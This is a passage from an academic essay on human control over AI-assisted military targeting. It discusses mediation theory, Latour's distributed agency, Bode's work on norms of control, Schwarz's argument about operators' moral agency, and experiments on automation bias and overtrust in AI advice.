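An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. On their view, the panel with one number is a poor tool, and a competent armed force will buy the better one with two sources. Engineers have studied since the Second World War how pilots misread instruments, and they still regard instruments as tools.

Mediation theory draws attention to how hard it can be to tell that a tool is bad. A carpenter can see that a nail is bent, but an officer can't see the vehicles that his screen omits. If he strikes the wrong van, the same screen may record the strike as a success, so someone has to check the display against the world by other means. An instrumentalist who counts the whole armed force as the user will leave this check to its testers, but then concedes that the officer's power to press "reject" gives him little control unless they have done it.

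The theory also challenges the idea that users already have their ends before they use a technology. The parents at the ultrasound clinic had to make a decision they had not asked for. Similarly, a force that can follow one man for weeks may come to regard killing particular men as a normal aim of war, whereas an earlier army would have aimed to capture a position. An instrumentalist would reply that the parents always wanted a healthy child, that rulers wanted particular enemies dead long before drones existed, and that the technology only made these ends easier to pursue. This reply is more convincing for the rulers than for the parents, because some parents would have preferred never to face the decision.

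The instrumentalist can also find support in the foundations of mediation theory. Verbeek holds that people and technologies constitute each other, so that neither comes first. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* argues that his case analyses seem to assume something purely human, which technology mediates only afterwards. The van example makes the same assumption, since it starts with an officer who wants to attack rocket crews and spare farmers, and then considers how well two panels serve him. The useful part of mediation theory therefore does not require the more radical claim that people and technologies constitute each other. A moderate instrumentalist can adopt that part if he accepts that a device affects its user's judgement.

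### Does the theory predict anything?

The claim that every device amplifies some things and reduces others is too general for any experiment to refute. Verbeek makes prediction harder still by accepting what Ihde calls multistability, the idea that the same device can become different things for different users. Inventors originally developed the telephone and the typewriter, for example, as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind. Even a device that people use as intended can have effects that nobody foresaw. Revolving doors keep out draughts, as their designers wanted, but people in wheelchairs can't get through them.

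*The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* describes postphenomenology as "a kind of toolkit", which seems fair. Researchers can use it to ask questions about a device, and the answers can be testable even though the theory is not. For example, the analysis of the two panels predicts that officers with the second one will ask about the phone more often and approve fewer strikes that depend on a single source. Researchers could test this by giving each panel to fifty officers and counting the questions and approvals. If both groups approved the same strikes, the analysis would be wrong about this screen, but the result would not refute the theory. The theory also can't be used to predict the size of the difference, such as whether it would be two strikes in a hundred or forty. That requires measurements of how people respond to machine advice.

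Verbeek wants designers to predict, before building a product, how it will affect what its users perceive and do, and to involve users, companies and pressure groups in making those predictions. When another Dutch philosopher, Hans Achterhuis, proposed deliberately building morality into devices, critics objected that this would take away people's freedom and put engineers in charge of everyone else. Verbeek answers that laws restrict freedom too, and that devices will influence people whether or not anyone plans it. But he concedes that laws, unlike devices, have a democratic origin. This matters for targeting software because a panel can steer officers by making them hesitate or by hurrying them, and no parliament is likely to debate either design.

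### Who is missing from the diagrams

Each of Ihde's diagrams starts with a single person. Davis complains that this kind of philosophy emphasises small-scale effects over large ones and offers too little on what ought to happen. Feenberg has long made the similar complaint that it is not political enough. In the van example, the diagrams leave out the commander who wants sixty targets an hour, the firm that found one number easier to sell than two, and the ministry that never asked for anything else.

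Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, finds two further gaps. Postphenomenologists have no criterion for choosing which devices to study, so they may focus on the newest device and miss a more important one. Their diagrams also never include an arrow from the technology to the person. Longo describes a case that would need one. Some experimental systems estimate an operator's workload from brain waves, heart rate and eye movements, and take over tasks when the estimate is too high. The operator often can't tell why the system has taken over or how it has classified her body. A commander could later use the same data to decide who is fit for promotion.

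These objections succeed against the method as most people practise it, but they do less damage to the idea of mediation, because commanders read screens too. If a general's display shows strikes per day and has no column for mistakes, it makes speed more noticeable and mistakes less so, as the officer's panel does, and affects many more vans. Ritter notes that Ihde's early programme was broader than the studies of single users that followed, and included the cultures in which people use technology.

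Longo goes further and traces influence in both directions between screens and institutions. A legal principle becomes a procedure, and the procedure becomes a prompt on a display. The "approve" button could well have originated this way, with states demanding human judgement, a ministry turning that demand into a required authorisation, and a contractor turning the authorisation into a button. In the other direction, habits at the screen become rules and records. If the panel shows only a score, the log will record that an officer approved a strike at 87 per cent. Investigators who read the log later will not learn that nearly all of the score depended on one phone.

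## Distributed agency: action by people and machines together

Theories of distributed agency hold that people and machines produce an action together, and that the action cannot be explained as a person merely using a machine. On this view, a reader who sees one officer named in a log is wrong to assume that one person carried out the strike on the van and that everything else was equipment. Even a moderate instrumentalist, who grants that a screen affects its user's judgement, will find it hard to accept that user and tool were never quite separate.

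### Latour's gunman

The best-known argument for distributed agency comes from Bruno Latour, the sociologist whose work Verbeek adapted. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), Latour set out to "give activity back to objects". He reworked the argument in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999).

Latour starts from the slogan that guns kill people and the reply, which Pitt endorses, that people do. He admits that he is caricaturing both camps. No gun-control campaigner thinks that guns fire themselves, and the National Rifle Association accepts that a gun makes killing quicker. He objects that both camps treat the man and the gun as already fixed before they come together. One camp holds that the gun turns a good citizen into a criminal, while the other holds that he was already one or the other and the gun changes nothing about him.

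In Latour's own version, an angry man wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so he picks up a gun. If he then does exactly what he had planned, the gun was only a tool. Or the gun's function may replace his plan. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears that neither the man nor the gun had before. For example, the man wanted only to injure someone, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour calls this translation, meaning a link between two things that changes both. The gun changes too, from a sporting gun into a weapon. FutureLearn's course describes the gun as a "mediator", which helps determine how the gunman achieves his goal, rather than a neutral "intermediary".

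Latour offers no experimental evidence that guns change what people want, which is a question for psychologists. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage reported that angered students gave another person more electric shocks when guns lay on a table nearby, but later researchers had trouble repeating the result. Even if the result holds, only the man has the new wish to kill. To say that the man and the gun together have a goal, Latour has to treat the gun's function as a kind of goal. He does so in a brief parenthesis, remarking that engineers prefer the word "functions". An instrumentalist will reasonably reject this step.

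Latour's idea of composition, which does not depend on that step, is that an action belongs to everything that had to come together for it to happen. A chimpanzee with a sharpened stick reaches a banana that neither the animal nor the stick would reach alone. On a larger scale, Latour writes, "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", because flying takes runways, fuel and mechanics as well as an aircraft. He allows that one participant may be the prime mover, but thinks that naming it doesn't explain the action. His view is close to the instrumentalist's reply that the real user of targeting software is the whole armed force, but Latour counts the aircraft and the software as parts of that force, while the instrumentalist counts them as its property.

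Latour uses "delegation" to mean handing a task to an object that keeps performing it after the people who arranged it have left. For example, people forget to shut doors, so builders fit a mechanical closer instead of paying a porter. He adds that a speed bump on a campus makes drivers slow down out of concern for their suspension rather than for students, although the chancellor at her window sees slow cars in either case. Likewise, a programmer who typed a cut-off of 0.8 into a settings file has delegated to the software a judgement about the risk to civilians, and an officer using it two years later sees only which vans appear on his screen.

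### Describing people and things in the same terms

Latour was one of the scholars who developed actor-network theory. Its rule is to describe people and things in the same vocabulary, at least at first, and to work out from the description which of them made a difference. The theory's term for any participant is "actant", defined in a passage Bode quotes as "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". An actant can be an officer, a phone, a ministry or a software update. Latour wants to avoid sorting participants into subjects and objects before studying what they did. He denies that he wants to extend subjectivity to things or to treat humans as objects.

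The name "actor-network theory" suggests more than the approach offers. Latour (1999) joked that four things were wrong with it: the word "actor", the word "network", the word "theory" and the hyphen. He described it as more a method than an alternative social theory. It is useful in an inquiry because it discourages investigators from stopping at the person who pressed "approve". However, it describes a phone and an officer in the same terms, so it leaves out what the officer believed.

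The literary scholar Katherine Hayles restores some of the distinctions that Latour removes. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, which does not require consciousness. Plants and many computer systems meet this definition, but a glacier does not because it cannot select between two valleys. She uses the term "cognitive assemblage" for an arrangement of people and technical systems through which information flows and is interpreted at several points. One of her examples is traffic control in Los Angeles, where sensors in the road send data to software that adjusts the signals while human operators watch and intervene.

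The strike on the van fits this description well. Software interprets a shape under a tarpaulin, an analyst interprets a phone record, and the officer interprets the resulting score. If the contractor later uses the officer's approvals as training data, his interpretation of this van will affect how the software labels the next one. Hayles's scheme separates the software from the missile if the missile only flies to fixed coordinates, because it then interprets nothing, whereas the term "actant" covers both. It is less clear that software finds *meaning* in anything, but it does select between possible labels, which is enough reason to examine its place in the chain separately.

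### Where people draw the line

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman began studying how people and machines act together at Xerox in the 1980s, where she filmed pairs of people trying to make photocopies with the help of a computerised guide. Each pair talked constantly about what the instructions meant, but the machine could register only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or lifting the cover. When it displayed an earlier instruction again, users couldn't tell whether they should repeat the step for the next page or had done something wrong. The people did nearly all the interpreting in what appeared to be an interaction with the machine.

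In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman argued that people draw the boundary between person and machine, rather than simply finding it, through how they build machines, demonstrate them and talk about them. A robot looks self-sufficient in a film that leaves out the engineers who prepare and restart it. The two descriptions of the US army's ATLAS, as an extra soldier and as a list of objects, put the boundary in different places for the same software.

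Unlike strict followers of Latour's rule, Suchman insists that people and machines are not equal. They shape each other, but people assemble and rearrange the machines. Her definition of AI, which Bode (2025) adopts, refers to computational techniques that "extract statistical correlations" from large datasets and does not suggest that an agent is involved.

### Bode's spectrum

Bode applies these ideas to the armed forces. She finds that in American and British military thinking, people rank above machines, and the strengths of each are expected to be combined. A British concept note of 2018, for example, proposes dividing tasks by "what humans are best and what machines are best at". Engineers have long made lists of such strengths, but critics reply that giving a task to a machine also changes the person's remaining work and may create new weaknesses. Someone who used to search the sky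 and now waits for an alarm has a duller job, and people are bad at staying alert when their work is dull.

Bode therefore places agency in the relations between people and machines rather than in either alone. She draws a line from human agency to machine agency and marks five unnamed practices along it. An officer who studies the drone video for ten minutes and uses the software only to find the right recording would be near the human end, while one who approves sixty vans in an hour would be near the machine end. Bode's research team, AutoNorms, told the United Nations in its *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* that systems that recommend actions can push practice towards the machine end by narrowing the options people consider. The team adds that armed forces will probably use many such systems together, so people may act on some of the outputs without exercising much agency over the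 whole.

Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, trace any "AI agency" back to human activity that has become invisible by the time somebody uses the system. They mean the activity of programmers, the workers who label training data, and the people whose data it is. Bode therefore does not use "machine agency" to mean a rival will. Some of the contrasts she draws between people and machines are also out of date. She lists an inability to say "I don't know" among the marks of machine agency, but engineers can build software that declines to classify a doubtful case.

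It may be wrong to place human and machine agency on a single line, where every step towards the machine is a step away from the human. Bode and Nadibaidze deny that agency is zero-sum. With the improved panel that shows how much of the van's score depends on one phone, the software does more work than before and the officer judges better. AutoNorms' definition of human agency suggests a more useful measure, which is whether people can understand a system and its effects in context, decide in good time, and act in a way that guarantees responsibility. An officer could gain on all three while the machine's share of the work grows. Bode is still researching the subject, in a project that runs until July 2028, according to the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction*.

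### Norms that nobody negotiated

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, argues that autonomous technologies are already part of existing weapons and have shaped how states think about human control. She is objecting to the way diplomats in Geneva talk, as though they were setting the standard of control for future weapons. Norms, which she defines as shared understandings of what is appropriate, can also grow out of designing, testing and operating weapons, without anyone stating them.

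Bode's main case is air defence. As missiles became faster, engineers automated detection and tracking, leaving operators to supervise and perhaps authorise fire within seconds. Crews trained on these systems and governments bought more of them. After some decades, human control normally meant an operator having a few seconds to decide whether to press a button. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode's report with Tom Watts, bases this account on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and on well-known failures, including the 2020 shooting down of an airliner over Iran. A lecture summary in the Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms* adds that the international debate then validated this emerging norm of human control without scrutinising its content.

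A norm of this kind is not customary international law, which requires a general practice that states accept as legally binding. Bode finds such a norm troubling because nobody has to defend it in public. Bode and Huelss argue directly against instrumentalism. In their view, autonomous weapons are more than tools that armed forces use, because these weapons shape what people regard as an appropriate use of force.

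The catalogue is good evidence that operators often have very little time, but weaker evidence that this practice produced a norm, since officials might have considered missile defence and decided that a few seconds were acceptable there and nowhere else. The Pentagon's 2012 directive can support either reading. It exempted from senior review certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. American warships had carried such guns since about 1980, so the practice came long before the rule, as Bode would expect. But the exemption is public and limited to cases where waiting could be fatal, which fits a deliberate decision. Bode's explanation would be stronger if forces with long experience of automated air defence also accepted less human involvement in other kinds of weapon than forces without that experience.

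Bode's sources also tend to cover failures more than successes. She cannot watch military exercises in Russia or China, so she compares public documents with informal conversations and with similar civilian technology. She said in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that cases of fratricide, in which forces hit their own side, often led people to speak more openly. Latour similarly observed that nobody in a lecture room thinks about an overhead projector's parts and makers until it breaks. Crews whose systems worked for thirty years leave less of a record, and some may have exercised better judgement than the recorded cases suggest.

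By June 2026 the negotiations partly reflected Bode's concern. In a statement for informal exchanges at the United Nations, Bode (2026) said that the draft's measures on human judgement and control appeared designed to keep such judgement and control from becoming "nominal", with people only seeming to exercise them, though the draft did not use that word. The final text, adopted in September, dropped several of the requirements that might have served this purpose, so whether human judgement and control are nominal now depends more on practice.

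### Three claims about machines

Writers on distributed agency often switch between three claims without saying so. The causal claim is that machines affect outcomes. The influence claim is that machines shape human choices. The agency claim is that machines are themselves agents.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Outcomes change when the machine changes and the people stay the same | A landmine kills a farmer |
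| Influence | People choose differently when a different device presents the same facts | Officers approve fewer strikes with the second panel |
| Agency | The machine meets a stated test for being an agent | Disputed |

The causal claim, that machines affect outcomes, is true of almost any equipment and hardly disputed. The claim that machines influence people's decisions requires comparing different people's choices, because a machine can change an outcome without changing anybody's mind. A jammed launcher, for example, prevents a strike that the officer still wants. Even if officers' choices do change, that does not show whether the screen they used chose anything. A clock on the wall may hurry an officer into approving a strike, but it would be odd to call the clock an agent.

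The agency claim depends on what "agent" means. If it means an actant, then every participant is an agent by definition, and the claim adds nothing to the causal claim. Coker (2018), in *Still ‘the human thing’?*, explains that for Latour agency covers whatever "allows" or "facilitates" an action, so even a hammer has it. A stricter test would be whether a system keeps pursuing a goal by new means when someone blocks the old ones. Researchers could check this by closing a drone's planned route and seeing whether its software finds another, and some software would pass. The strictest test is whether the system acts for reasons that it understands and could reconsider, and finding another route would not be enough to show that.

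How soldiers treat a machine is poor evidence of whether it has agency. Johnson et al. study soldiers' tendency to attribute human traits to machines. If a tank crew names its targeting assistant and defers to it, that supports the claim that the machine influences the crew, but not the claim that it has agency, because people also name ships, which have no agency.

Even if machines had agency, that would not make them responsible. Coker, who applies Latour's ideas to war, notes that the German army mobilised 1.8 million horses in the First World War and 2.7 million in the Second. He concludes that horses and machines have greatly enhanced human agency but are not agents as people are. A horse is closer to being an agent than a classifier is, since it has wants of its own and may refuse to go forward, yet no army blames a horse for where its rider took it.

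Bode's evidence about air defence is relevant to the causal and influence claims, the only ones her argument needs. Her phrase "the substantive agency of AI technologies" suggests the third claim, which she does not establish. She could drop the phrase with little effect on her argument.

### Does a network dilute blame?

The main objection to distributed agency is that it gives people an excuse. If everyone and everything in a network acted, a commander can say that he was one participant among hundreds, and so can the company that sold the software. Latour's wording invites this objection. He writes that neither people nor guns kill, and that "responsibility for action must be shared" among the actants. But a gun cannot answer for what it does, so if responsibility were a fixed quantity, any share given to the gun would reduce the gunman's share and nobody would answer for the difference.

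Defenders of distributed agency reply that describing causes is different from assigning guilt. A fire investigator may list dry timber, a strong wind and a man with a match as causes, but a court will convict only the man. They also argue that guilt is not a fixed quantity to be divided among the people involved. If two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, and both do so knowing that the target is a hospital, each is fully guilty.

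The reply is correct, but it means that actor-network theory cannot by itself establish who is to blame. To decide that, investigators need to know what each person knew and could have done, and a vocabulary designed to describe people and phones in the same terms leaves that out. At this stage, defenders of the theory would have to reintroduce the distinction between people and things, which Suchman never dropped.

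A description of the network can also make it harder for people to avoid scrutiny. It would include the analyst who supplied the phone record and the programmer who set the cut-off, as well as the officer named in the log. Investigators would still have to judge how much blame each person deserves, but they cannot do so until they know who was involved.

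## The argument that AI weapons weaken the operator's moral agency

In her 2021 article on meaningful human control, Schwarz argues that AI-enabled weapons restrict the abilities people need to act as moral agents. She doubts that operators of these weapons are usually in a position to judge a strike. A person can therefore be in the loop and still lack the kind of control that governments promise. Investigators need to know whether an operator was able to judge a strike before they can decide how much blame the operator deserves.

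She does not number her steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. A person's control over a lethal act is morally meaningful only if she acts as a moral agent.
2. To act as a moral agent, she needs adequate knowledge of the situation and the likely outcome, a decision that is her own, and time to reach it.
3. AI-enabled weapons restrict all three, through cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on their operators.
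4. Nobody can rely on training, design or procedure to remove these limits.
5. Therefore nobody can ensure that human control over such weapons is morally meaningful.

Schwarz writes "I am doubtful" when she asks whether the necessary level of control is possible, but she does not claim that operators never act as moral agents. She also thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal standard because it secures a minimum of human involvement. In her shorter 2018 version, the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, she warns against assuming that a weapon that meets this standard also leaves its operator able to make a moral decision.

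### Guidance control

For the second premise, Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process in her that actually produced the action, such as deliberation or habit.

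The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains "moderately reasons-responsive" with a dancer called Matilda, who is enjoying her waltz too much to stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000 or more. This pattern is sane, but she would fail the test if she would stop for exactly $1,000 and not for $1,001. The mechanism that produces her action must be able to recognise reasons (receptivity) and act on them (reactivity), and some of those reasons must be moral. It need not respond to every good reason, since otherwise nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible.

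The mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also have formed these beliefs in an appropriate way, rather than through brainwashing, for example.

Applying the test to the officer at the screen means keeping his way of deciding the same and changing the reasons, for example by supposing that a child had climbed out of the van. He probably would have rejected the van if he was studying the video, but the child would have made no difference if he was approving his fortieth van by habit and looking only at the score.

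Perhaps the sight of a child would jolt the officer out of his habit. Critics say that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to tell whether this would be the same mechanism responding to a strong reason or a different mechanism taking over. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a drug addict who can resist only when a strong reason gives him more energy or focus, and they say that a different mechanism is at work when he does. By that reasoning, the officer's habit is unresponsive to reasons even if the officer himself would respond to the child.

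Guidance control does not require the power to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to, while a demon stands ready to make him play if he shows any sign of stopping. The demon never intervenes, so Zappa plays freely even though he could not have done otherwise. An operator therefore does not lose guidance control merely because she has no chance to cancel a launch. Schwarz's demand for time has to rest on receptivity, since noticing a reason takes time.

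If being responsible requires taking responsibility, someone who refuses to see herself as responsible might escape responsibility, although people often blame her for that refusal. Schwarz's second premise therefore works better as an account of what armed forces should want from operators than as a list of what excuses them.

### The cognitive and epistemic limits

Schwarz takes the cognitive limit from roboticist Noel Sharkey's 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. People reason deliberately about new or weighty matters and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they decide quickly, but they suppress doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. Schwarz argues that people tend to reason this way when they work with computers, and that automation bias makes the problem worse. This would explain why the officer is hardly judging for himself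 by the fortieth van.

She finds a second mechanism in Suchman's work. People cannot observe each other's intentions directly, so they infer them from behaviour and assume there are reasons behind it. They do the same with a machine whose workings they cannot see, and may come to treat it as the expert and themselves as novices.

Both mechanisms could make an officer less receptive to reasons, but it is less clear that they stop the decision from being his own. An officer who trusts an intelligence analyst too much still makes his own decision. Schwarz thinks human advisers are different because operators know something about them. If a commander's orders put dark-skinned people at greater risk, an operator who knows the commander's prejudices may recognise the problem and object. Schwarz cites studies in which the software of self-driving cars detected dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably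 than light-skinned ones. An operator without access to such studies would not know to object. This is a good reply, but it does more to show that operators lack knowledge about the software than that their decisions are not their own.

The epistemic limit is that software can use only what somebody has turned into data. Labelling works well for fixed categories, such as chairs and cats, and less well for relationships, such as friendship and enmity. Deciding whether the man beside the van is a fighter or a fighter's brother bringing bread requires knowledge of relationships.

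Schwarz also gives the example of a neural network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but learned to recognise the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. She does not mention that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who described this classifier in 2016, chose the pictures to produce the fault so that they could test whether people would notice it. The example therefore illustrates how such an error arises but is not evidence of how often it does.

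Her other example is a network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. She presents this as fact, citing a 2017 blog post, but it may never have happened. Computer scientists have told the story for decades with varying details, and nobody seems to have found the original experiment. The wolf classifier illustrates the same point and has a known source.

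Operators have trouble catching errors like these because the software can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a targeting program might learn to associate rocket crews with farm tracks because crews hid there in the region where its training video was filmed. It may give correct answers in that region for months. If the front then moves to a valley where only farmers use the tracks, the program will label their vans as rocket crews with the same confidence, and the officer will have less reason to trust his doubts because the program has been right before.

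### Wiener's warning and the three seconds

Schwarz takes the temporal limit from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but argued that this might happen only long after the machine had finished its task. He was answering the view that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, and therefore always remains open to correction. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from earlier games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

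A working off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator of a fast machine may not find out in time that she should use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position his body is in.

Schwarz applies the warning to two systems that defend ships, the automatic gun Phalanx and the missile launcher SeaRAM. Both detect, evaluate and fire within seconds. Invented numbers for the battery at the airfield illustrate how much time that leaves a person to act. A cruise missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it 6 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 20 seconds. The interceptor flies at 600 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 1.5 kilometres away to keep debris off the airfield.

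| What takes the time | Seconds | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the track and the computer identifies the object | 4 | 16 |
| The display shows the alert | 1 | 15 |
| The launcher turns and fires | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| The interceptor flies 1.5 kilometres | 2.5 | 10 |
| The missile would cover its last 1.5 kilometres | 5 | 5 |
| The officer reads the alert and presses a button | 2 | 3 |

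The officer has three seconds to judge. In that time she might remember that a friendly aircraft is due, but she could not phone anyone to check. If the radar detected the missile at 12 kilometres instead, she would have 23 seconds. If the missile flew at 450 metres a second and the radar detected it at 6 kilometres, a battery on automatic would fire with one second to spare. A battery that waited for her would fire two seconds too late, even if she took no time to think.

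In these cases, the missile's speed limits how long the operator has to decide. The white van may stay parked for an hour, but the officer at the screen has only one minute to assess it because someone wants sixty decisions an hour.

Schwarz also argues that predictive software creates its own urgency because it directs people's attention to what they should do next. The 2018 version suggests that this could change how people interpret "necessity" and "imminence" when they justify lethal force. For example, if a panel indicated that the van would probably leave within ten minutes, waiting would begin to look like a decision to let it escape. This is plausible, but Schwarz gives no case of this happening.

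### Does moral skill decay?

Schwarz thinks the damage may outlast any single decision. If operators leave hard judgements to software, they get less practice and may become worse at making them. She calls this the "de-skilling" of moral faculties. Armed forces that adopt a technology to reduce morally risky decisions could lose the competence to make them. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz connects this with Anders's idea that people who work among machines become "co-machinistic" and adopt speed and optimisation as their own standards.

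Individuals might lose a skill, and institutions might also change their idea of what good moral reasoning is. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) is mostly about institutions. Schwarz criticises the calculation of "collateral damage", the civilian harm that planners expect from an attack, for turning a moral question into a number. An officer who has stayed below the permitted number may think he has nothing left to consider. She also blames some moral philosophy, especially the many variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. She grants that Philippa Foot, who devised the problem, did not intend it as a formula. Renic and Schwarz (2023) observe in *Crimes of Dispassion* that people increasingly present systematic killing as desirable in war, despite its association with some of the worst episodes in history.

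Neither the 2021 article nor the 2025 essay measures anyone's moral judgement before and after working with AI. Moral judgement may also decay less than a skill such as navigation, because officers keep using it in the rest of their lives and few soldiers ever had much practice in deciding whom to kill. The specialised ability to notice that a supposed rocket crew is behaving like a family moving house could fade more easily. An armed force could test this by asking officers to judge recorded cases without software, before they start using it and again a year later. Military planners estimated collateral damage before they had AI targeting, so AI can at most have strengthened that institutional habit.

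### Training, better displays and earlier decisions

The fourth premise, that nobody can rely on a remedy, is the easiest to attack. Schwarz concedes that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the cognitive limit. She replies that AI systems need frequent updates, so the operator's understanding of a system's behavior goes out of date. She also cites Richard Breton and Éloi Bossé, who argue that people can intervene usefully only when a situation matches something in their long-term memory. Her reply works well against software that changes every month, but an armed force could keep one version for a year, retrain its officers at each change and accept somewhat worse software.

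Better displays can help with the epistemic limit. When Ribeiro and his colleagues showed 27 students which parts of the pictures the wolf classifier had used, 25 mentioned the snow, compared with 12 beforehand. Faults in real systems may be less obvious than snow. Schwarz acknowledges such work but thinks the mismatch between human and machine perception is partly built into the technology. As with the two-source panel, reading the extra information may also make the temporal limit worse.

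Wiener suggests a different remedy. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he writes, they should make sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". The air-defence officer did something like this when she set the battery's limits. She had guidance control at that point, because she would have set different limits if somebody had told her that an air ambulance was due. It therefore matters much less that she had only seconds, or no time at all, to decide at the launch.

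Schwarz writes that knowing the outcome specified for a system is not enough. For the battery, that knowledge may be nearly enough if somebody tracks friendly and civilian flights and switches the battery off when one approaches. Otherwise, a good decision at midnight could kill the crew of an air ambulance diverted to the airfield an hour later. Schwarz is right about software that has learned its targets, because the officer cannot see how it defines them.

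### People without AI

Soldiers acted quickly and in ignorance long before AI. A sentry who fires at a shape in the dark has perhaps a second to decide, and bomber crews in the Second World War often could not see what they hit. If morally meaningful control requires everything in the second premise, much of ordinary warfare has lacked it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has made a similar comparison in arguing against critics of autonomous weapons. Software can also add to what people know, since the officer at the screen might never have learned about the phone in the van without it.

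Schwarz partly anticipates this. She says that people in technologically advanced forces have always worked within systems they could not fully understand, and that AI will make this much more pronounced. This claim about degree is easier to defend than a sharp distinction between AI and all earlier technology, but it has to be shown for each system by comparing it with what it replaces.

An instrumentalist may reject the first premise instead. On this view, control is meant to hit the right targets and spare civilians, so whether the operator deliberates does not matter as long as fewer civilians die. Schwarz replies that killing should remain morally troubling. She also argues, following the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, that only people can feel pity. A soldier who feels pity may spare an enemy whom the law would let him kill. This is a reason to want a moral agent at the screen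 that does not depend on error rates, though it does not apply to an air-defence battery firing at cruise missiles, which carry no people.

The argument as a whole also applies better to an officer at a screen who must approve or reject sixty vans an hour, because that officer faces all three limits at once. Phalanx and SeaRAM are her best examples of speed, but neither has to distinguish a fighter from a farmer. Nobody had to act within seconds on the output of the wolf classifier, her best example of hidden error.

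Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing ethical risk is commanders using AI as a pretext. Filler puts more weight on choice than Schwarz does, since a commander who uses a pretext could have acted otherwise. This emphasis seems right for the time limit at the screen, which the commander could change. If the commander asked for six vans an hour instead of sixty, the officer would have ten minutes for each. He could watch the video and call the analyst about the phone, but he still would not know what the software had learned to classify as a rocket crew.

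## Evidence on how people decide with machine advice

Ten minutes for each van would help the officer only if he used the time to notice the software's errors. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people notice such errors, at first mainly in aviation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook or ignore contrary information. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, as the officer would if he approved the strike on the van while the video showed children getting out of it. It also causes errors of omission, in which people miss something the machine did not flag. For instance, the officer might overlook a real rocket crew driving across his screen in a lorry because the software had drawn no frame around it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite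 good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

An officer who relies on a machine is biased only if he trusts it more than its accuracy warrants. If the software is right about 95 vans in 100 and the officer alone would be right about 70, he should usually follow it.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. This evidence is old and concerns a simple alarm, but recent military experiments have mostly tested errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, so less is known about errors of omission, where people miss something the machine didn't flag. One partial exception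 is *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats. They relied on automatic cues to a sensible degree, but the cues did not make them better at finding threats. When tired, they also became more confident in their false alarms.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments presented to participants as drone warfare. Participants saw a series of eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

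The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
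| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted ended up doing worse than chance. They were unsure of their first answers, and they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. It often makes sense to defer to an adviser you believe is better at a task, but their mistake was to believe this without evidence. Nobody told them the results, so they could not find out that the robot's advice was random.

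The officer at the screen is in a similar position if he seldom learns what was in the vans. The resemblance is otherwise limited, because Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit soldiers and designed the task to feel grave, not to imitate military target identification. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot had less influence when following its advice would mean killing people.

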